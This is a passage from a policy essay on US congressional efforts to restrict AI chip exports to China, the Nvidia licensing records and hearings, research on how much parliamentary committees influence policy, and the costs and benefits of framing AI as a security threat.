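He also disputed that older chips are safe to sell. He argued that total computing power matters more than the efficiency of each chip, so a Chinese developer with enough H200s could make up much of the gap. His argument is persuasive, although a larger number of older chips uses more electricity and is harder to run as a single system.

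China's own policies weaken the argument that selling it American chips will keep it dependent on them. China already had a policy of technological self-reliance, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* points out, and it restricts foreign firms once Chinese ones catch up. The Chinese government also decided when Chinese companies could start buying the H200. By rationing imports, it can use American chips to fill a temporary shortage while still protecting Huawei's market. The opposing claim, that China would build up its chip industry at the same speed whatever the United States did, is also unproven.

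Democrats relied more on the law. On 22 December Elizabeth Warren and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on the Senate and House committees responsible for export controls, demanded the licensing information that the 2018 Act requires Commerce to provide. According to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military*, they pointed out that the Act commits the United States to restricting exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. The Justice Department had recently called chips like the H200 "integral to modern military applications".

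Some former officials objected to the fee, saying the government should not trade national security decisions for revenue. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might examine whether the government has the authority to take a share of licensed sales.

### What the three bills would do

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025. Its original cosponsors included Moolenaar and Rick Crawford, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the effort in the Senate. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, opposed the bill, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). Mast's committee still approved it on 21 January by 42 votes to 2, Roll Call (2026) reported.

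The bill would treat chips rather like weapons. The June 2026 version, Mast's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would require Commerce to send two congressional committees the details of a proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it. Officials would also have to certify that the buyer had not directly or indirectly supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking, and would not do so in future. Congress could then block the sale by passing a joint resolution.

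That last power is limited because the president can veto a joint resolution. Trump vetoed three in 2019 to protect arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. The certification might restrain officials more, because Chinese law can require companies to help the security services, and an official who vouched for a large Chinese technology firm would be taking a considerable risk.

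The bill sorts chips mainly by "total processing performance", which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A chip scoring 4,800 or more would fall under the review procedure, and one scoring 21,000 or more could not go to China at all. According to Nvidia's published specifications, the H200 does about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so it would need individual approval. Chips from the next generation, Blackwell, score well above 21,000.

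The ban on the strongest chips has no end date, but the June text would have let officials start changing the thresholds two years after giving Congress an AI strategy. This probably explains why Lau and colleagues call the ban in a later version permanent, while Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, says it would last at least 18 months. The June text would also have cancelled every existing licence for covered chips.

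The Chip Security Act is meant to curb the smuggling of AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced it in 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version. The Commerce Department would have to require some way to track where exported chips are or to monitor stocks of them, so that a buyer in Singapore, for example, could not secretly send them on to China. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November 2026, however, Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install Nvidia's own tracking software.

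The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in both chambers, would restrict the machines that China needs to make its own chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, then impose the controls on foreign companies directly. An earlier draft would have banned firms like ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China. According to Eastland, the current version would instead require those firms to get American permission.

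The MATCH Act partly addresses the argument that a ban on chip sales will drive China to make its own chips. China will find that much harder if it cannot buy chipmaking machines either, although it may then put more effort into building those machines itself.

### The licensing records

On 19 November 2026 Mast published records of the licences companies had sought and received. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) calls this the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the 2018 Act.

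Companies had asked to send 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved about 879,000. Tencent's share was 150,000, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's 4,000. These four companies, which accounted for 31 per cent of the approved chips, were on the Pentagon's list of companies linked to the Chinese military when the records came out. Chris McGuire, a former official, called this "astonishing" and questioned whether Commerce had done any serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

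The records make Commerce look slightly better than that figure does. Only Tencent was on the list throughout the period. The Pentagon added the other three companies in February, withdrew them and did not list them again until June, after the approvals, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Commerce also approved only about a quarter of the chips requested, and Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 it wanted. But Tencent, which the Pentagon had listed in January 2025, got 150,000 chips, or 17 per cent of the total.

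None of the approved chips had reached China by May. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of licensing, told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia's sales of H200s in China then grew to $2.4 billion in the three months to October, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue. It has since stopped the shipments. Nvidia says the licences carried strict conditions and covered limited volumes, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*.

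The disclosure showed more about what the administration had been willing to allow than about what China had obtained. That was the right thing for a committee that oversees the licensing department to find out. Mast had a legal right to the documents and could name the buyers, whereas British MPs had to rely on ministers' answers.

### The Nvidia hearings

By then a scandal had drawn much more attention to Nvidia's relations with the government. On 29 October The New York Times had reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive at the Singapore firm Megaspeed, to be a Chinese intelligence asset, and that she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China denies this, and nobody has publicly proved it.

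The affair matters for oversight because Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, was under investigation over suspected chip smuggling. Commerce agents had spent months on the case when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed the proper procedure. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned eleven days later, after Trump pressed the board to take him back. Senators from both parties could now ask whether the president was protecting a company that his officials were supposed to regulate.

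Mast's committee and the Select Committee questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December. Mast accused him of "willful blindness" and complained that he kept saying he did not know or could not remember. The next day the two committees heard from Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. Members told reporters that Teter had contradicted Huang and left them doubting how seriously the company took compliance, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). No public transcript exists to check this against.

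Huang testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He admitted that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. He also said that "until recently" he had not seen the company's place in geopolitics clearly enough. Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*. The hearing did not establish how many chips had been smuggled or who at Nvidia had known.

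Nvidia appointed a chief compliance officer and set up a board committee on national security and export controls, according to Tom's Guide's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling*. Lutnick is due before the Senate committee on 17 December. Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not attend.

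### Chip controls in the defence bill

The same coalition had lost a year earlier, in 2025, when Banks tried to use the annual defence bill to pass the GAIN AI Act. The act would have given American customers the chance to buy AI chips before Nvidia could sell them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and the negotiators removed it from the bill.

Banks got AI OVERWATCH into the Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill in July 2026, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. The version the House passed had nothing comparable, although Mast had offered his text as an amendment. In September Nvidia and AMD again asked the administration to get the provisions dropped, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

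This time the lobbying seems to have failed. In November the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Eastland reported the next day that AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act would go into the final bill with minimal changes. The full text was not yet public, and both chambers still had to pass the bill.

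The administration had also issued a Commerce rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, a practice that had been an easy way round the controls. It also requires licences for chips going to five countries with a high risk of smuggling, including Singapore and Malaysia, with an exception for American companies. The rule adopts Trump's new vocabulary and calls the products "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors".

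Commerce had finished this rule before Mast published his records, so the records cannot have caused it. The scandal and the bills may have sped it up, and the House had already passed a separate bill on remote access. A later administration could withdraw the rule without asking Congress, so members have good reason to want the restrictions in law as well.

### Why both parties support chip controls

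Fear of losing control of AI has not produced a comparable majority in Congress, but this is not because Republican voters are indifferent. Wiblin cites polling in which almost 80 per cent of them wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed the technology down.

Members who favour chip controls only have to believe that China is a rival and that its armed forces will use AI, which nearly all of them already did. They don't have to accept a disputed forecast about AI. They also have a law, a licensing office and experienced committees to work with. The controls would cost little, because Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China. A pause in training, by contrast, would affect the main business of every leading American developer.

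Republicans can also oppose Trump on chip sales to China without sounding disloyal. Moolenaar defended Trump's first-term policy, and Trump himself has often said that China should not get Blackwell chips. Democrats can attack the administration's closeness to a rich company.

But both sides appealed to rivalry with China, so that argument did not settle the policy. Trump defended the sales as a way to stay ahead of China, while Mast opposed them because China might "overtake us in the AI arms race". Supporters of the GAIN AI Act could make the same argument in 2025, and the bill still failed. The main changes by December 2026 were the scandal, the licensing records and a heavy Republican defeat in the midterm elections.

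### Whether chip controls help or hinder safety

Chip controls could help people who worry mainly about losing control of AI. If Chinese developers fall further behind, American companies can spend longer on testing without being overtaken, and the US government may gain the leverage for a treaty that Wiblin hopes for. The Chip Security Act could be especially useful, because inspectors enforcing a limit on training would need to know where the chips are.

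A lead in AI makes people safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety. None of the three bills would require American companies to test or delay a model. AI OVERWATCH would instead require an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", with a plan to win the AI race. Officials would also have to certify that each sale left enough chips for American buyers. Chips that Nvidia cannot sell in China may therefore go to American data centres, which would move frontier development without reducing it.

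Beijing could also respond by spending more on its own chips and machines. If that succeeded, Washington would lose its leverage and have no licensing records to consult. The Victory Strategy might produce some evidence on this, because it would have to assess whether access to American chips would lead China to make fewer of its own. The administration has defended the sales for a year on the assumption that access would have this effect.

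Chip controls also do little to prevent the theft of AI models. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing trained models from American companies. China would still need chips to run a stolen model for many users, but it would not have had to pay to train it, and the United States would lose much of the time it had gained from the controls.

Senators who fear losing control of AI and senators who fear China would disagree most directly about what to do with a U.S. lead over China in AI. The former would want to give up some of it to slow development, while the latter would want to extend it. They would probably also disagree about a treaty that limited AI development in both countries.

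## Whether parliamentary pressure works and whether the language of security helps

It is hard to say how much congressional committees contributed to the chip controls that were close to becoming law in December 2026. Political scientists have asked the same question about legislatures in general, but much of the detailed work covers Westminster and predates frontier AI.

### How often ministers accept a committee's advice

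*Assessing the impact of parliamentary oversight committees* (2013), by Meghan Benton and Meg Russell, is the best-known study of British select committees. It covers seven Commons committees between 1997 and 2010, including Defence, Foreign Affairs, Home Affairs and the Treasury. Benton and Russell used the government's written replies to code whether ministers had accepted each recommendation. They checked separately whether the government had carried it out, because a department can accept a recommendation and never act on it, or reject one and quietly adopt it later.

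Ministers accepted around two fifths of the recommendations, and the government eventually carried out a similar share, at least in part. That is a good result for committees that cannot compel the government to act. But many recommendations ask for very little, such as a review or a published strategy, which the department may already have been planning. Recommendations for large changes succeeded less often, though about a third still did. A large change may need money from the Treasury, time for a bill and an admission that the existing policy was wrong. A committee can also raise its acceptance rate by asking for less, so a high rate may only reflect cautious recommendations.

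The figures are old, and committees have become more prominent since 2010, when MPs began electing their chairs and members. Civil Service World's *The increasing importance of Parliamentary select committees* reports that press mentions of the Home Affairs Committee rose from 302 in 2010 to 2,033 in 2012, and that mentions of all committees rose to between 2.5 and 3 times their earlier level within four years. Publicity may help a committee, but press mentions don't measure whether it changed policy.

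Committees rarely find out what they have changed. The Institute for Government's *Select committees under scrutiny*, a study of three inquiry bodies in the 2010–15 parliament, found that the Commons system was not set up to learn about the impact of individual committees. The Institute interviewed more than forty people and advised committees to spend more time on softer sources of influence, such as expertise.

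### Private members' bills

Backbench bills have a much lower success rate. MPs and peers introduced 2,516 between 2010 and 2024, and 110 of them, about 4 per cent, became law, according to the Institute for Government's *Private members' bills*. Three quarters of the 110 came from MPs who had won a place in the Commons ballot. Only five were Ten Minute Rule bills, the type Alex Sobel used to propose a ban on superintelligence.

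Even the 4 per cent figure overstates what backbenchers achieve, because government departments draft some of the successful bills and hand them to MPs who have won a place in the ballot. In early January 2026, almost 18 months into the session, the government listed four Commons private members' bills that had become law, according to Parallel Parliament. One was about dogs, one about dogs, cats and ferrets, one about liability in the space industry, and one about absent voting in Scotland and Wales.

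Most of these bills run out of time, and few are voted down. Only about a quarter had a second reading debate scheduled. Speeches have no time limit, so an opponent can talk until the sitting ends. Stopping the speech takes the votes of 100 MPs, and that many are seldom present on a Friday. If a bill needs new public spending, the government can also block it by declining to move the motion it requires. A bill that passes its second reading and gets a committee date in its first House has a better than even chance of passing.

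Extensive public attention does not guarantee success either. The assisted dying bill, which the Labour MP Kim Leadbeater introduced in October 2024, ran out of time after 18 months of debate. The Institute for Government points out that private members' bills, unlike government bills, cannot carry over into the next session.

A failed bill can still change the law if the government adopts its idea. In June 2018 a single Conservative MP, Christopher Chope, blocked a private member's bill to criminalise upskirting, the secret taking of photographs under someone's clothes. The government then introduced its own bill. The original bill counts as a failure in the statistics, though its supporters got what they wanted. The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, has noted that members often use private members' bills to influence government policy.

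The ban on upskirting was easy for a government to adopt because the offence was narrow and hardly anybody defended the behaviour. A ban on superintelligence would affect a valuable industry and an ally's companies, so ministers are more likely to adopt a smaller part of the programme, such as incident reporting, than the ban.

### Influence before a vote

Parliament can also influence a bill without visibly defeating the government. *Legislation at Westminster* (Russell and Gover, 2017) challenges the common view that Parliament has little effect on the law. The research covered 12 government bills, 4,361 proposed amendments and more than 120 interviews with people involved.

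Most successful amendments are the government's own, but the record can hide the opposition's influence. A minister often asks an opposition member to withdraw an amendment, promises to consider it, and returns a few weeks later with a government version. The record then shows a failed opposition amendment and a successful government one. Russell, Gover and colleagues discuss in *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process* how this makes it difficult to judge whether a non-government amendment has succeeded.

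Some of the influence comes earlier still, because a minister who expects to lose a vote may concede before it takes place or leave an unpopular clause out of the bill. Political scientists call these anticipated reactions. *Conclusion*, the summary chapter of Russell and Gover's book, lists them as one of six "faces" of parliamentary power. The others are visible amendments, setting the agenda, exposing the government to scrutiny, supporting it, and a subtler process in which ministers and officials come to take Parliament's wishes into account by habit when they write policy.

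The claim that Parliament influences government is rather hard to disprove. A concession counts as evidence of influence, but so can the absence of one, since the government may have already acted to avoid a fight. LSE's *Book Review* (2017) praises the quantity of evidence behind the book but notes that these anticipated reactions are especially difficult to assess. It adds that no measure exists of how many select committee recommendations become law through amendments.

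### Congressional investigations and presidential approval

An acceptance rate would be less useful for Congress, which can pass laws the president dislikes and often investigates him with no particular recommendation in mind. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler measured the political damage instead. In *Investigating the President* (2014), they compared more than 3,500 investigative hearings from 1953 to 2006 with presidential approval polls and found that more investigation was followed by lower approval.

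An unpopular president may attract more investigations, so the correlation alone does not prove that hearings cause the damage. The researchers also ran a survey experiment, in which an accusation of misconduct hurt the president's standing more when it came from a congressional committee than when it had no congressional source.

This finding suggests that presidents have a reason to avoid hearings, and perhaps to change a policy so that they end. It does not measure how often presidents do so. It applies only loosely to an AI company, which worries more about customers, investors and regulators than approval ratings.

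### Why it is hard to give credit

Suppose a committee recommends that AI companies report serious incidents, and six months later the government announces that they must. The committee may have persuaded ministers, or officials may have been working on the plan already. A serious incident in the meantime could have convinced everybody. Ministers might also have feared a backbench rebellion. The announcement would look much the same in each case.

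MPs and ministers are unreliable sources on whether a committee's report changed policy, because MPs want credit for popular measures and ministers gain little from admitting that a critic was right. Researchers can do somewhat better by comparing drafts of the policy from before and after the report, or by checking the policy for an unusual detail that only the committee had proposed. Both methods need documents that governments seldom publish while a policy is still controversial.

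Campaigners tend to count results they can trace to their own work. The evaluation of ControlAI's outreach relied mostly on signatures, since a member who signs a few weeks after a briefing probably did so because of it. A change in the law would be far better evidence of success, but it has so many possible causes that no campaign can easily claim credit for it.

### How legislators talk about AI

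If direct pressure often fails, members have good reason to choose their arguments carefully. Because far more voters have jobs than have opinions about superintelligence, most campaigners who want limits on AI could talk about jobs instead of security.

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, examined how politicians discuss AI and work. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026 and searched them in many languages for passages on the subject. They then used a large language model, whose coding they validated, to classify whether each speaker presented AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers, and what the speaker wanted to do about it.

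| Response | Share of mentions |
|---|---|
| Enablement and investment, such as help for firms and infrastructure | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction, such as safeguards, bans and robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | 20.6% |
| Compensation, such as unemployment insurance | 2.3% |

When these politicians proposed something about AI and work, they wanted to promote the technology about two and a half times as often as restrain it. Even in 2026, the subject came up in fewer than 1 per cent of all speeches.

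Positions differed greatly by party. The radical left most clearly supported restriction, Greens were evenly divided between restriction and enablement, and social democrats leaned towards enablement. The radical right joined the mainstream right in favouring adoption, although workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. After controlling for party family, country and year, Chueri and Törnberg also found that parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition. A party's warnings about AI may therefore soften once it takes office.

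The study does not cover speeches about AI as a security threat, so it can't show whether that language works better. But it does show that speakers in debates about work usually respond to AI by calling for more of it, which is why someone who wants restrictions might try the language of security.

Hearings are harder to study on this scale because witnesses do much of the talking. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines a smaller sample, the six hearings on AI oversight that the Senate Judiciary Committee recorded in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. The researcher coded passages of one to six lines to find the assumptions about AI that witnesses shared, and listed who had and had not been invited. One hearing was on journalism and another on election deepfakes, so "oversight of AI" covered much more than security. Because a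 committee chooses its witnesses, testimony is better evidence of what senators heard than of what they believe.

### The case for calling AI a security threat

Supporters of security language argue that governments will control AI better if they call it a security threat. They assume that doing so gives AI a higher priority, brings in agencies with the right expertise, and justifies burdens that politicians would not accept for ordinary regulation.

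Calling AI a security risk helps to some extent, because it puts AI on the security agenda. The Jakarta Post argued that AI companies used to dealing with technology ministries then have to deal with defence establishments, security agencies and heads of government. These people can get decisions made quickly. However, AI has to compete with other security issues, such as Russia, and it got little space in the national security committee's 2026 report.

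Whether the second premise holds depends on the threat. An intelligence agency knows a lot about hackers, foreign spies and how to protect the next target after a secret is stolen, so it is well suited to dealing with misuse and the theft of models. It has no comparable experience of AI systems that resist their developers. In Britain the officials who study that problem work at the AI Security Institute, and many other specialists work for AI companies. Bringing in the Ministry of Defence would add little knowledge of loss of control and might make scrutiny worse. The Institute for Government found a "particularly unproductive relationship" between the ministry and the Commons Defence Committee in the 2010–15 parliament, though other ministers and MPs might have got on better.

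The third premise is the weakest. Ordinary regulation already imposes heavy burdens. Health law makes drug companies spend years on trials before they may sell a medicine. In 2020 the British government closed much of the economy with regulations under a public health Act. The EU put its duties on frontier developers into a single-market law. People accept heavy burdens when they believe the danger is serious, whatever the law is called.

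A government that can give a security reason has more legal freedom to block chip exports, because world trade rules contain an exception for essential security interests. The exception would be less useful for restricting what its own companies may build at home, where trade rules usually matter less.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also depend on governments using their new powers and money to restrain AI. They could just as well use them to build it faster. Restraint follows fairly naturally from the control frame but not from the rivalry frame, which President Trump uses.

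### What the language of security can cost

A security threat gives the executive a reason to keep information secret. Some secrecy is sensible, since nobody should publish instructions for making a biological weapon with a chatbot. But outside researchers have found many of the known weaknesses in AI models, and they can't check a classified test. Members of Parliament would also find it harder to tell whether ministers were withholding a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

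A legislature that believes a threat is urgent may give ministers broad powers and examine those powers later. The British Parliament, for example, never rejected a proposed ban in its debates on terrorist organisations. AI companies could face similar orders and have little chance to challenge the evidence behind them.

Security language can also narrow the debate. A minister preparing for rogue AI may have less time for people denied benefits by faulty software, and experts on discrimination or labour law are less likely to be invited to national security meetings. These problems already affect people, whereas superintelligence is still hypothetical. Supporters of the security frame would reply that one catastrophe could do more harm than all of them, which would justify the focus if the catastrophe is likely enough.

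Treating AI as a security issue also tends to favour military uses. Defence departments are customers for AI, so when they take charge of AI policy they will want to buy the technology as well as control it. If a campaign succeeds in making AI a defence issue, the armed forces may face fewer restrictions than anyone else, as they already do under the EU's AI Act.

The most serious objection is that talk of security can start or speed up a race. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the risks of describing AI as a race from the risks of an actual race. Either could encourage developers and governments to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. The description can do harm by itself because each side has to guess what the other is doing. If American senators keep saying that the United States must win, officials in Beijing have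 a reason to spend more, and that spending then seems to justify what the senators said.

Companies can benefit from the language of security. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms have promoted the race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the research behind the Transformer article, so the two sources are less independent than they look. But the companies' motive is plain enough, because they can use the race to argue against rules that would slow them down.

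Not all security specialists think that winning the race is the answer, either. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the rapid race between the United States and China may itself be one of the greatest risks. It argues that traditional arms control suits artificial general intelligence badly, and discusses alternatives, including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. Even if everyone accepts that AI is a security threat, therefore, there is no ready-made treaty to adopt.

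### Asking for oversight in the same language

Supporters of security language can reasonably reply that the objection about a race applies mainly to the rivalry frame, because China and the United States would share the danger from an AI system that nobody could control. But speakers cannot decide which frame their audience will hear. If a British peer warns about rogue machines, for example, a newspaper may report the speech as a reason for Britain to beat China.

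Another reply is that the executive already treats AI as a security matter, so if legislators refuse to use the word "security", ministers, generals and companies will decide what it means without them. This argument is persuasive in Washington, where the government has described AI as a rivalry between countries for years. It was less persuasive in Britain before 2025, while the government still had an institute for AI "safety".

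A parliament can also argue that if AI is dangerous enough to justify exceptional powers, the people who use those powers need exceptional supervision. Members can demand a legal right to see test results, in private where necessary. They can make emergency orders lapse after 28 days unless parliament votes to keep them, require a public report by a fixed date, and insist that a court can review the evidence. They can do all this without denying the threat, so ministers cannot easily dismiss them as complacent.

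Parliamentary pressure works best if members write these conditions into the law that grants the powers, while ministers still need their votes. Once the law passes, the government has the powers it wanted and much less reason to bargain.

Party loyalty is another obstacle, especially in parliamentary systems, where most members of the majority want the government to look good. *Parliamentary oversight and the effects of controlled institutional settings on behavioural logics* (2025) argues that members behave less like partisans in oversight committees with stronger, more controlled settings. This gives some support to a permanent AI committee with fixed procedures and access to secret material, like the one that oversees the British intelligence agencies. Its members might question ministers more honestly in a closed room than in front of cameras. But voters would have to take their conclusions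 largely on trust, and campaigners wanting to know whether the AI Security Institute had found a dangerous model would still have to wait for the government to tell them.
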